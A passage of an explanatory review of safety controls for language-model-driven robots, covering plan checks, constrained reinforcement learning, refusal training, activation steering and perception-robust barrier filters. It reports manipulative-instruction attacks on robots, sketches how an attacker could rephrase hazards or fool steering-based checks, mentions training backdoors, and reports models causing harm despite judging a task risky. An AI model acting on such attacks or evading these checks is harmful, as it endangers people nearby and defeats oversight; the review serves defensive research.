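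The model writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G for "always" and F for "eventually", while ¬ means "not". If a person is standing in region 2, the rule against harming people might become

G ¬goto(region 2)

This forbids the robot from ever driving there. A rule against blocking an exit is about order as well as place:

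G (goto(exit) → F ¬goto(exit))

If the robot goes to the exit, it must later go somewhere else. A plan that passes the exit on the way to the kitchen satisfies the formula, but a plan that ends at the exit does not.

RoboGuard joins all the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as it processes each step of the plan. If the machine finishes in an accepted state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard rejects the plan and returns the safety formula instead. The robot repeats the check as its map grows. In one trial the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that stopped it from driving into them.

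Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the approved plan always satisfies the formulas, but not that the formulas capture what the designer meant. In their tests, the failures came from translating the designer's meaning into formulas, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the model did not reason step by step before writing the formulas, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

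The attacks used manipulative instructions to try to make a mobile robot do things such as hit a person or block an emergency exit. Against attacks prepared in advance, RoboGuard reduced the success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. When an adaptive attacker could see the map, the formulas and RoboGuard's reasoning, 5.2% of attacks succeeded. The attacker could not alter the map.

RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, but most of these were simple requests such as counting chairs or inspecting a plant. This result is little evidence of how often it would wrongly block safe tasks that come close to breaking a rule, such as delivering a hammer to a carpenter.

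### Checking each action

RoboGuard checks a whole plan against a map. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, instead check each action just before the agent carries it out. Their rules have three parts, as in this one for a household robot:

- **Trigger:** the robot is about to pour a liquid.
- **Check:** the object under the liquid is not on a list of things that may get wet.
- **Enforce:** stop.

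The robot may water a houseplant because it is on the list, but it stops before pouring water on a laptop, which is not. Other rules can make the robot ask the user for permission, carry out a different action or have the language model reconsider. The check itself adds only milliseconds.

These checks depend on someone having written the right rule. In a simulated home, AgentSpec's hand-written rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, and success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But the researchers had based those rules on detailed descriptions of the risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from a small set of examples, about 96% of the actions they flagged were truly risky, but they missed 29% of the risky actions. In a later comparison on a different agent, a version of AgentSpec caught far fewer hazards.

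*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that writes its own rules for each situation. A vision-language model lists the objects in view and properties such as whether they are sharp or switched on. It then retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of earlier actions and writes a short test in code. For example, turning on a microwave is usually harmless, but the test can block it if there is a fork inside.

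The guardrail also checks what the robot has already done, using three types of rule:

| Type of rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | One action must come before another | Take the fork out before turning on the microwave |
| Obligation | One action must follow another within a set number of steps | Turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on |
| Adjacency | One action must follow another immediately | Turn off the tap right after filling the cup |

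If the robot breaks one of these rules, the guardrail adds the missing action and lets the original plan continue. This is safer than just blocking the next step, which would leave the stove on.

The memory grows as the robot works, so the guardrail can apply what happened in one kitchen to the next. The guardrail saves a new case only if the test ran without an error. This shows that the code works but not that the judgement behind it was right, so a mistaken rule could influence later decisions.

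*RoboSafe* also tested its guardrail on a physical arm with two dangerous tasks. In one, the arm had to pick up a knife and swing it around. The guardrail let the arm pick up the knife, then stopped it. Waiting makes sense because many harmless tasks involve picking up a knife, but it left the robot holding the knife.

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists other systems that check plans. SafeGate uses an automated logic solver, LogicGuard criticises plans using temporal logic, and PROTEA has a separate language model judge them.

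### Harms that the checks can and cannot express

Motion filters and plan checks cover different harms, as four household examples show.

| Harm | Motion filter | Plan or action check |
|---|---|---|
| The forearm knocks over a vase | Can prevent it, if the filter covers the forearm | Cannot, because the plan omits the arm's path |
| The robot leaves the stove on | Cannot | Can, with a rule about sequence |
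| The robot pours water on a laptop | Only if someone defines a forbidden region above the laptop | Can, with a rule about pouring |
| The robot hands a knife to a child | Cannot tell it from handing over a toy | Only if the check can identify both the knife and the child |

In the last example, h stays positive throughout because the arm touches nothing and stops a few centimetres from the child's hand. A larger forbidden zone around the child would also stop the robot from handing over a toy.

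A filter can cover some harms of this kind if another system first expresses them as geometric constraints. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) uses a language model to generate constraints from the context and a barrier filter to enforce them. For example, a zone could be forbidden only while the robot holds a knife. The filter would still not guard against dangers that the language model overlooked.

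Strict avoidance is also the wrong rule when the task requires contact. A robot that helps someone put on a coat has to touch them, and the harm depends on how hard it pushes. Agarwal limits the method to objects that the robot should leave alone.

A plan check can forbid the handover with a rule such as "never give a sharp object to a child", but this works only if the agent's map or object list distinguishes children from adults. The rule also doesn't cover how the robot carries out the step. If the plan is "hand the knife to the cook", the check may approve it even if the robot would hold out the blade.

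A plan check can't help with a VLA that writes no plan. An alternative is to train the policy to avoid hazards. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark that covers both collisions and hazards that depend on meaning, found that more varied training data made VLAs safer but did not completely correct their errors about meaning.

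## What happens when the policy itself is changed?

Retraining can make a robot much less likely to cause harm, and the robot then needs no extra module while it works. In simulation, one training method cut safety violations by 84%, and another cut the completion rate for hazardous tasks from 33% to 4%. Neither method guarantees safety, because a retrained policy can still cause harm in scenes unlike those it was trained on.

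Researchers can also steer the activations that shape a robot's motion without changing the policy's weights, which takes less compute than retraining. They have used this to change how a robot grips a mug and which of two objects it picks up. But steering too strongly can leave the arm unable to do its task or make it move dangerously.

### Training with a limit on harm

Most VLAs learn by copying demonstrations, which rarely show a robot what to avoid. Reinforcement learning instead lets the policy act, scores the result with a reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward counts only finished tasks, the policy may learn to knock over a vase while reaching for a spoon, since breaking the vase doesn't lower its score.

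Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, added a second score, the safety cost, which rises by 1 with each violation. Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ b

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, cₜ is the safety cost, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later events less weight. E is the average over many episodes, and b is the limit. The full method has a separate limit for each kind of violation. The researchers set the limits at 20% of the safety cost of a policy trained only for task success.

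To enforce the limit, training subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The penalty λ rises while the average cost is above b and falls while it is below b. Suppose a shortcut through a narrow corner earns a reward of 1 but causes three bumps, for a total cost of 3. With λ = 0.1, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the policy keeps taking it. Once λ reaches 0.5, the shortcut is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the policy learns to go around.

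The policy was trained in simulated homes designed to include five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that had passed out of view, crowded fragile objects, objects balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, which starts from the same kind of policy but is trained only for task success.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per episode, FLaRe | Cost per episode, SafeVLA |
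|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 84%, while the success rate rose by about 3 percentage points on average. On tasks that Zhang and colleagues made practically impossible, SafeVLA tended to explore briefly and then stop, with an average cost of 2.2, while FLaRe kept colliding with things and averaged 71.7.

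The training scenes mattered as much as the limit. When the same training took place in one-room scenes without the built-in trouble, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Unfamiliar colours at test time nearly doubled the cost of fetching, to 15.3, still far below FLaRe's.

The limit applies to an average, so it permits an occasional serious accident. Every violation also counts equally, so touching a lit stove adds no more to the total than bumping into a door. Even after training, the robot committed about eight violations each time it fetched something. Hu and colleagues, who built the AEGIS motion filter, object that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective, with no mechanism to enforce a boundary once the robot is at work.

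SafeVLA also avoided obstacles on a physical two-armed robot. But separate software first converted the camera images into object positions, so this test provides little evidence of whether the policy can recognise hazards in raw images.

### Two ways to improve the training

A penalty on every violation can make a policy timid even where nothing is dangerous. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, therefore apply safety training only in situations that call for it. They train a second network to estimate

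V(s) = the highest value, over all policies, of the lowest γᵗℓ(sₜ) from state s onward

The safety margin ℓ is positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. If V is negative, every way of continuing leads to a violation. For example, a cart rolling too fast to stop before a wall has a negative V even before it hits the wall. Training uses only the task reward where the network estimates that the robot can stay safe, and only the safety estimate elsewhere.

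ShieldVLA's safety cost was 21% to 74% lower than SafeVLA's in all five simulated settings. Its success rate, counting only episodes without violations, was 13 percentage points higher on average. By this measure, SafeVLA completed 34% of fetching tasks, compared with the 64% its own team reported when episodes with violations also counted. ShieldVLA's success rate ranged from 32% to 68% across the five settings. Its developers have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

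Learning by trial and error also requires errors, which are expensive with a real arm and real glassware. In *SafeDojo* (2026), the policy practises inside a world model, a network that predicts future video frames from the current image and a planned motion. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy proposes 16 different sequences of motion for the same starting image and instruction.
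2. The world model generates a video of what each would lead to.
3. One classifier estimates from the frames whether the task succeeds. Another network estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step.
4. Training favours the sequences that do better than the group's average, using an adjustable penalty on contact much like SafeVLA's.

The researchers trained the world model and the contact estimator on 1,500 simulated episodes per task set, half of them with collisions. They then compared several methods on SafeLIBERO, all starting from the same version of OpenVLA-OFT. They trained the policies only on level I, where the obstacle is near the target, so level II tests them on obstacle positions absent from their training.

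| Method | Level I, success | Level I, success without collision | Level II, success | Level II, success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.12% | 39.00% | 52.12% | 43.38% |
| AEGIS filter | 32.38% | 28.50% | 33.13% | 30.50% |
| SafeVLA | 54.25% | 45.00% | 56.50% | 49.50% |
| SafeDojo | 64.50% | 53.25% | 57.00% | 49.62% |

SafeDojo beat SafeVLA by about 8 points on the kind of scene used in training and by almost nothing on the new kind. Training in generated video evidently helped, but the extra benefit did not carry over to other obstacle positions. The AEGIS filter lowered this policy's success, although it had raised π0.5's, so a filter's side effects depend on the policy it corrects.

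The outcome also depended on the starting penalty, which an engineer has to choose. On one task, a starting penalty of 0.2 gave 58% success without collision, while 0.6 gave 26%. On a physical arm, SafeDojo completed 70% of attempts at five tasks without a collision, though the number of trials was modest.

The contact estimator learns only whether the robot touches an obstacle, so it can't train a policy to keep a gasoline can off a stove.

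### Teaching a policy to refuse

HazardArena, the set of paired safe and unsafe scenes from Chen and colleagues, covers dangers of that kind. The researchers fine-tuned four VLAs on safe demonstrations alone, and as the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. Putting a power bank on a cooktop takes most of the same skills as putting one on a tray.

They then mixed in an equal number of refusal demonstrations, in which the robot starts towards the work area and returns to rest. The table gives averages over ten pairs of simulated tasks.

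| Policy and training | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks taken to the nearly irreversible point |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, safe demonstrations only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter, with refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0, safe demonstrations only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0, with refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

After refusal training, the policies rarely reached even the nearly irreversible point. Their success on the safe tasks hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from a general loss of skill.

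However, the policies were weak to begin with. π0 failed at almost two thirds of the safe tasks, and VLA-Adapter at three quarters. An unsafe success rate of 33% was therefore close to the highest π0 could reach. These results can't show how much refusal training would reduce the performance of a policy that normally succeeds.

In a test on a physical arm, refusal training cut π0's average unsafe success from 39.6% to 0.4%, while safe success went from 46.0% to 47.4%. π0 was already competent at the handover task, which used a soft mannequin in place of a child. Training cut unsafe handovers from 82% to 0%. Safe handovers fell from 89% to 83%, a drop small enough to be chance.

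In simulation, the policies largely learned to refuse tasks involving power sockets and stoves. The remaining failures clustered where the safe and unsafe versions look and read almost alike, as in some handovers to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training can teach surface patterns instead of an understanding of danger. The wording of the instruction provides one such pattern because it usually changes along with the hazard. For example, one version names a tray and the other a cooktop, so a policy could score well by refusing whenever the instruction contains "cooktop". A policy that had learned to refuse at the word "gasoline" might still obey "put the can on the stove" when the can holds gasoline.

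### An outside judge for the same scenes

Chen and colleagues also left the policy unchanged and had a vision-language model halt the robot whenever it judged the task unsafe. This judge assesses the scene at the start of the task and again about every 20 steps. The researchers varied what it received:

| Judge | Input | Unsafe scenes flagged | Safe scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image and text | 86.7% | 15.0% |
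| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text only | 100% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image only | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and text | 83.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text only | 91.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image only | 24.2% | 12.6% |

With text alone, both judges caught more unsafe scenes than with text and image together, but they also stopped far more harmless tasks. The image mostly helped them recognise safe tasks. With the image alone, the smaller judge flagged everything and the larger one missed three quarters of the hazards. This is unsurprising, because a picture of a power bank near a cooktop doesn't show where the robot is about to put it.

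The larger judge's errors varied by hazard category. Given both inputs, it caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a wallet. It also wrongly flagged a third of the safe scenes in the fire category. A better judge could fix these errors without anyone retraining the robot. The percentages describe the judge's verdicts rather than completed harms, so they can't be compared directly with the 4% for the retrained π0.

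### Steering speed, height and choice of object

SAFE-Dict weakens hazards listed in its dictionary. Other steering methods start from the behaviour an engineer wants, such as a slower movement or a different grip.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, began with a block found in every layer of these networks. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

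FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x)wᵢ

The vectors wᵢ stay the same after training, and the input x determines their weights fᵢ. To learn what each vector represents, the researchers checked which words it would make the network most likely to output. They grouped vectors associated with words such as "slow" or "up", and steered the robot by fixing the weights of one group at a chosen value.

In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 28% farther on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group. On a physical arm running π0-FAST, the "low" group lowered the arm's path, but the "high" group made little difference. In the speed test, the "slow" group had an effect, but the "fast" group had almost none. However, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands in that test while software calculated what the steered ones would have been, so the test doesn't show how the arm behaves when steered with the "slow"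 group.

Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

Fixing the weights pushes the network equally hard whether or not the robot needs correcting. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measure first. They fit a linear formula that predicts some feature of the behaviour, such as the height of a lift, from a layer's average activation x:

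p = w·x + b

If p lies within the permitted range, they change nothing. If it exceeds the upper limit m, they add the smallest vector that brings it back to the limit:

u = (m − p)w / ‖w‖²

Suppose the formula predicts a lift of 14 cm and the limit is 10 cm. Adding u changes the prediction by w·u = 10 − 14 = −4 cm, which brings it to 10 cm. A safety filter also makes the smallest change needed, but it corrects the command itself, whereas this method corrects a prediction about the behaviour.

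The researchers tested the method on π0.5. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice. The wine bottle test was run in simulation, and the other tests used a physical arm.

| Preferred choice | No steering | Reworded instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Buurmeijer and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
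| Banana, not metal fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass, not plastic bowl, for the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are strong results for an edit that adds about 1% to the computing time. The researchers edited the vision-language stream, so the results fit the earlier evidence that this stream selects the goal. Still, each perfect score comes from only 50 attempts, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The robot also only had to pick up the right object, not finish preparing the food.

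Someone had already decided that plastic must not go in the oven and had labelled robot runs accordingly, so the method enforces a known preference and does not discover new hazards. For height limits, clipping the commanded motion also worked well, so steering seems most useful for choices that are hard to express as a distance.

### Steering the action expert

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), Miao, Kim and colleagues edit the action expert, using only 15 recorded attempts per task. They sort the activations into those from successes and those from failures. For each group, they calculate what fraction k of each direction to keep:

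k = v / (v + 1/a²)

Here v is how much the activations vary along the direction, and a sets how much of the weaker variation survives. They then combine the two groups to retain what is prominent in successes but not in failures. In the simple case where both groups vary along the same directions, the combined fraction is

k = 1 / (1/k₊ + 1/(1 − k₋) − 1)

where k₊ comes from the successes and k₋ from the failures. With k₊ = 0.9 and k₋ = 0.1, the result is 0.82, so the direction keeps most of its strength. With 0.9 in both groups it is only 0.10, because a direction common to both outcomes doesn't help to tell them apart. During a task, the software blends the filtered activation with the original.

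COAST raised π0.5's success on ten long LIBERO tasks from 43% to 80%. This test used a partly trained version of π0.5 because the finished one rarely fails. On three physical tasks, success rose by an average of 40 points. These results show that edits to the action expert can improve a policy as well as damage it. But COAST optimises task success, and putting gasoline on a stove would count as success if that were the task. An engineer could instead sort the attempts into safe and unsafe ones, but Miao and colleagues did not test this.

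Jin and colleagues found that switching off one prominent feature can disable π0.5's action expert. When they weakened a feature gradually instead, success dropped from normal to almost nothing over a narrow range of strengths.

The effects of amplifying features were also hard to predict. On two bowl-moving tasks, the researchers amplified three features that their method had ranked as important and three chosen at random. One feature on each task made the robot lift the bowl higher, by 6.1 cm and 7.2 cm, without causing any failures. One of those two features had been chosen at random, so the ranking was a poor guide to which feature would change the height.

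Jin and colleagues limited how far they scaled the features on a physical arm, because strong edits could cause large movements that endanger the robot and people nearby. The instruction told the robot to approach either the red chips or the yellow ones. Within that limit, suppressing features in the last layer left the gripper farther from the chips of the requested colour. Jin and colleagues could not reliably control which colour the robot approached, and they did not establish what edit strength would be safe.

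### Cost, reversibility and deliberate circumvention

Steering takes much less data to set up. SafeVLA needed 15 million simulated training steps for its simpler tasks and 25 million for fetching, while Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their formulas to 50 recorded runs. The gap is smaller for a robot with many duties, because steering needs new labelled runs for each preference. One round of refusal training can cover many hazards, and the trained policy then runs at its normal speed.

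Steering is also easier to undo than retraining. Setting its strength to zero restores the original policy immediately, and an engineer can apply it to one task and not another. Undoing retraining means reloading the old weights, which removes all the learned changes at once. Later training may also weaken the effects of retraining. Fine-tuning on safe tasks alone increased hazardous behaviour in HazardArena, so a customer who fine-tunes a refusing policy on new chores might weaken its refusals, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

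Neither retraining nor steering makes an individual action predictable. SafeVLA limits harm only on average, and Buurmeijer and colleagues control a prediction that may be wrong. Retraining has the better record so far, with large reductions in harm over many scenes and tasks. The steering results come from a few behaviours, each with its own carefully chosen setting.

Much less is known about deliberate circumvention. The tests of SafeVLA and ShieldVLA changed colours and lighting, so they measured reliability rather than resistance to an attacker. The survey by Li and colleagues lists published attacks on VLAs, including backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with the training so that a hidden trigger later causes chosen behaviour. An attacker could plant a backdoor during retraining, because safety demonstrations are also training data.

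An attacker could describe a hazard differently to get past a policy that has learned to refuse certain phrases. If the defence is steering, the attacker could look for an input that keeps the predicted behaviour within its limits while the arm does something else. Both attacks are predictions, not results from these studies.

Miao and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the same steering mathematics to push a policy towards failure, and that a steered robot's movements are hard to tell from an unmodified one's. They recommend that operators log every edit and monitor the robot's actions separately.

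## What happens to each control when the agent sees wrongly?

Most decision-side controls have their own perception module, so a perception error can make the control fail as well as the agent. A motion filter lets the arm hit a vase if the filter misjudges the vase's position. A plan check approves a route through a person who is missing from its map.

Engineers can make these controls more cautious when perception is uncertain. In simulation this prevented many accidents, though some robots then stopped before finishing their tasks. Extra caution does little against a danger that no sensor detects, such as a hot pan. Accurate perception isn't enough either, because agents often recognise a hazard when asked about it but still cause the harm.

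### Where the controls get their information

RoboGuard's plan check is only as accurate as the robot's map, and AgentSpec's rule about pouring works only if the software correctly identifies the object under the liquid. Feng and colleagues warn that attacks on a robot's perception can cause unsafe actions that checks on a plan's meaning don't catch. An ordinary detection error can do the same.

For motion filters, the safety proof that Hu and colleagues give for AEGIS spells out the dependence. It makes three assumptions about perception:

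1. **AEGIS has identified the right obstacle.** Because it picks only one, a second object in the arm's way gets no protection.
2. **The points measured on the obstacle are accurate.** To remove stray points, the software discards the 20% farthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster. This can also cut off a real part of the object, such as the handle of a jug.
3. **The ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper.** A handle missing from the measured points may stick out of the ellipsoid.

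If any of these fails, the filter can still satisfy its own condition at every step while the gripper hits something.

Other controls depend on perception too. Software can't paint out a gasoline can that it fails to detect, and a retrained policy can't refuse a task because of a hazard it doesn't recognise. A fixed limit on the arm's speed or force works without a camera, but it applies equally to safe and dangerous tasks.

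### A vase in the wrong place

In the earlier barrier function example, the arm had to stay at least 4 cm from a vase. The filter allowed it to approach at 2h per second, where h is the distance to spare. Suppose the camera places the vase 10 cm away, but the true gap is 3 cm. The filter calculates h as 6 cm and permits an approach at 0.12 m/s. With the correct distance, h would be −1 cm and the filter would make the arm retreat.

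If the policy keeps pushing forward and the 7 cm error stays constant, the arm touches the vase after about a third of a second. At that moment, the filter estimates that the arm still has 3 cm to spare.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) simulates this kind of error by shifting the estimated state farther inside the safe set than the true state. An ordinary barrier filter then lets the system cross the safety limit. An error in the other direction would make the filter stop the arm too early, which is safer for the vase but may leave the task unfinished.

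### Widening the margin

One remedy is to assume that the estimate is wrong by as much as it could be. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, do this in three steps:

1. Find a bound ε on the distance between the estimated state x̂ and the true state.
2. Calculate how much an error of that size could change each term in the barrier condition.
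3. Subtract that amount, so that any command that passes is safe for every state within the bound.

The new condition is

ḣ(x̂, u) − ε(A + B‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

A and B describe how quickly the condition's terms can change with the state. The part with ‖u‖, the size of the command, is needed because an error in the state can also change the command's effect.

For the vase, A is 2 per second and B is zero, so the fastest allowed approach speed becomes 2(h − ε). The table shows the result when the estimated distance is 10 cm.

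| Error bound ε | Fastest allowed approach | Closest allowed distance, as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 m/s | 4 cm |
| 2 cm | 0.08 m/s | 6 cm |
| 7 cm | None; retreat at 0.02 m/s | 11 cm |

With a bound of 7 cm, the robot responds correctly to the misplaced vase. But the bound also applies when the camera is accurate, so the robot could no longer pick up a spoon lying 8 cm from the vase.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tests the idea on a Segway that had to stop before a line. The simulation added a 0.4 m error to the Segway's position estimate. At a commanded speed of 1 m/s, the Segway crossed the line after three seconds with the ordinary filter but stayed behind it with the robust one. The paper also applies the method to a physical Segway with a stereo camera.

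The guarantee requires a bound on the estimator's error that holds for every image. Dean and colleagues explain that, to meet this requirement, a learned estimator needs enough training examples near every state the robot might reach. In one of their simulations, the Segway stayed safe with a camera-based estimator trained on 800 images. However, the largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the run didn't quite meet the theorem's condition.

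If the margin is wide, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. In that case, Dean and colleagues let the filter violate the condition slightly, at a heavy penalty in the optimisation. This keeps the robot moving but gives up the strict guarantee.

### When the conditions change

An error bound measured in a bright kitchen may not hold in a dark one. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) therefore makes the margin grow with the perception network's uncertainty. The method computes the largest ratio of actual error to estimated uncertainty on familiar data, then multiplies it by the current uncertainty during operation to get the margin, ε. If the ratio were 2 cm per unit of uncertainty, an uncertainty of 3.5 would give a 7 cm margin.

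One study trained a simulated car's perception on small round obstacles, then tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars. One version of the study's method measured uncertainty with SCOD, which compares each input with the training data. The other measured it by how much an ensemble of networks disagreed.

| Filter and obstacles | Reached the goal | Stopped short | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
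| Ordinary, familiar obstacles | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, new obstacles | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive with SCOD, new obstacles | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive with ensemble, new obstacles | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Both adaptive filters prevented every collision in 1,000 runs, but the ensemble's larger margins left the car stuck in two thirds of those runs. The change was more extreme for a four-legged robot with a camera, whose collision rate with the ordinary filter rose from 2% in clear scenes to 97% with simulated fog and an obstacle of a new shape. Both adaptive filters reduced this to zero, but the robot had no destination, so the test can't measure how much useful movement they prevented.

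These results are good, but they don't establish that the margins were correct. In the car test with SCOD, the predicted range contained the true distance only 20.6% of the time. Yun and Azizan say high coverage was not their goal, and they describe the evidence for safety as empirical. They also didn't compare their method with a fixed margin, so they didn't measure the advantage of adapting the margin.

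### Allowing only actions that are safe in every likely state

A single distance estimate doesn't suit questions such as whether a burner is on. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace the single estimate with a set of likely states:

1. Assuming perfect perception, software calculates which actions are acceptably safe in each state.
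2. Conformal prediction uses labelled images kept out of training to set a cutoff. The perception network then returns every state that passes the cutoff, so that the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
3. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

If a camera image leaves both "burner on" and "burner off" in the set, a household version would block putting a towel on the stove but still permit putting it on the table.

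The researchers tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft, using camera images from a small wheeled robot as a stand-in. The network had to choose among 15 states, made up of five positions on the taxiway and three headings. As the required coverage rose from 95% to 99.5%, the aircraft became less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But the sets of states also grew, and the aircraft more often reached a point where no action was safe in every state in the set.

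At 95% coverage, the aircraft completed more runs than with a shield that assumed perfect perception. At higher coverage it completed fewer, because it often got stuck. Engineers would then need a fallback, such as taking another image or calling a person.

The 95% coverage applies to individual images. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong set in 30 images would be 79% at 95% coverage and 14% at 99.5%. A wrong set needn't cause an accident, but a robot that works all day will produce many of them.

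The coverage also requires exchangeable data, which roughly means that new images come from the same mix of situations as the calibration images. Fog could break this assumption, and so can the shield. Scarbro and colleagues point out that their calibration data don't come from a shielded aircraft, which would visit a different mix of places. They suggest recalibrating on data collected with the shield running, but leave that to future work. Their proven bound on reaching an unsafe state over a whole run applies only when perception is perfect.

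### Acting on the riskiest plausible estimate

Runtime perception correction leaves the controller unchanged and gives it a more cautious estimate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied this to a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead:

1. They recorded about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs in different weather.
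2. From these, they trained a network to produce a set of true states that could lie behind each output.
3. At each moment, software picks the riskiest state in the set, for example the one with the shortest distance to the car ahead.
4. The controller acts as if that state were the true one.

If the set for the misplaced vase ran from 3 to 10 cm, the software would use 3 cm, and the ordinary barrier filter would make the arm retreat.

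The researchers combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With learned perception, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. Correction kept those nine safe and prevented the accident in 33 of the other 45, or 73%. In these 33, the car took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

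Miao, Darir and Mitra attribute the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the predicted set, which contained it 91.2% of the time on test data. The choice of controller apparently mattered too, since one controller accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another had none. A controller that steers more gently may recover from an occasional bad estimate.

The method also requires that an action safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the others. Braking for the nearest plausible car usually meets this condition. A robot arm between two vases may not meet it, because moving away from one vase means moving toward the other. Checking every state in the set, as the conformal shield does, avoids this problem but may leave the arm with no permitted action.

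### Hazards that no sensor shows

All three remedies assume the sensors carry some information about the danger. Dean and colleagues state this formally by requiring each measurement to correspond to exactly one state. A hot pan and a cold one can look identical, so an ordinary camera doesn't meet this requirement for temperature.

Conformal prediction can meet its target and still miss the dangerous cases. Suppose 99% of the pans in the calibration data were cold. A network that always answered "cold" would be right 99% of the time, enough to meet a 95% target, but wrong about every hot pan. Raising the target until the network's answers included "hot" would make the robot treat every pan as hot, which is safe but inconvenient.

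A thermal camera would help, and so would memory. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a method for household agents, which never have access to the full state of the home. The method keeps a running record of objects, their properties, their current states and their relationships. An agent that recorded a pan on a lit burner two minutes ago can infer that the pan is hot. It can't infer this from its record if someone else used the stove before the agent entered the kitchen.

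Memory can also go out of date. When the robot's arm blocks the view of an object, the KNOWS filter from Park and colleagues keeps using the object's last position. This works only if the object does not move while hidden.

Benchmarks often leave such hazards out. The prompt in *CAPSafe* (2026) tells the agent that a heat source returns to room temperature as soon as it is switched off, so the agent never has to reason about leftover heat. Other work comes closer to covering these hazards. *EMBGuard* (2026) includes hidden or partly obstructed sharp objects among its hazards, *SPOC* (2026) tests safe planning when the agent can observe only part of the home, and *HomeSafeBench* (2025) requires the agent to explore a home and choose its own views to find hazards.

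### Seeing the hazard and acting anyway

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which every hazard is visible from the start. Its simulated home has 91 hazardous scenes where the only safe response is to refuse, such as one in which a microwave door will hit a cat if the robot closes it.

The researchers gave 12 vision-language models the same images and instructions in two settings. In one, the model only had to say whether carrying out the instruction would be risky, and in the other it controlled the robot. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns leave out failed attempts that caused no harm.

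| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

Across all 12 models, 37.4% of episodes ended in harm. The simulator doesn't model heat or breakage, so "harm" means the robot produced a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. The risk question covered only hazardous instructions, so a model that tends to label everything risky would also score well on it.

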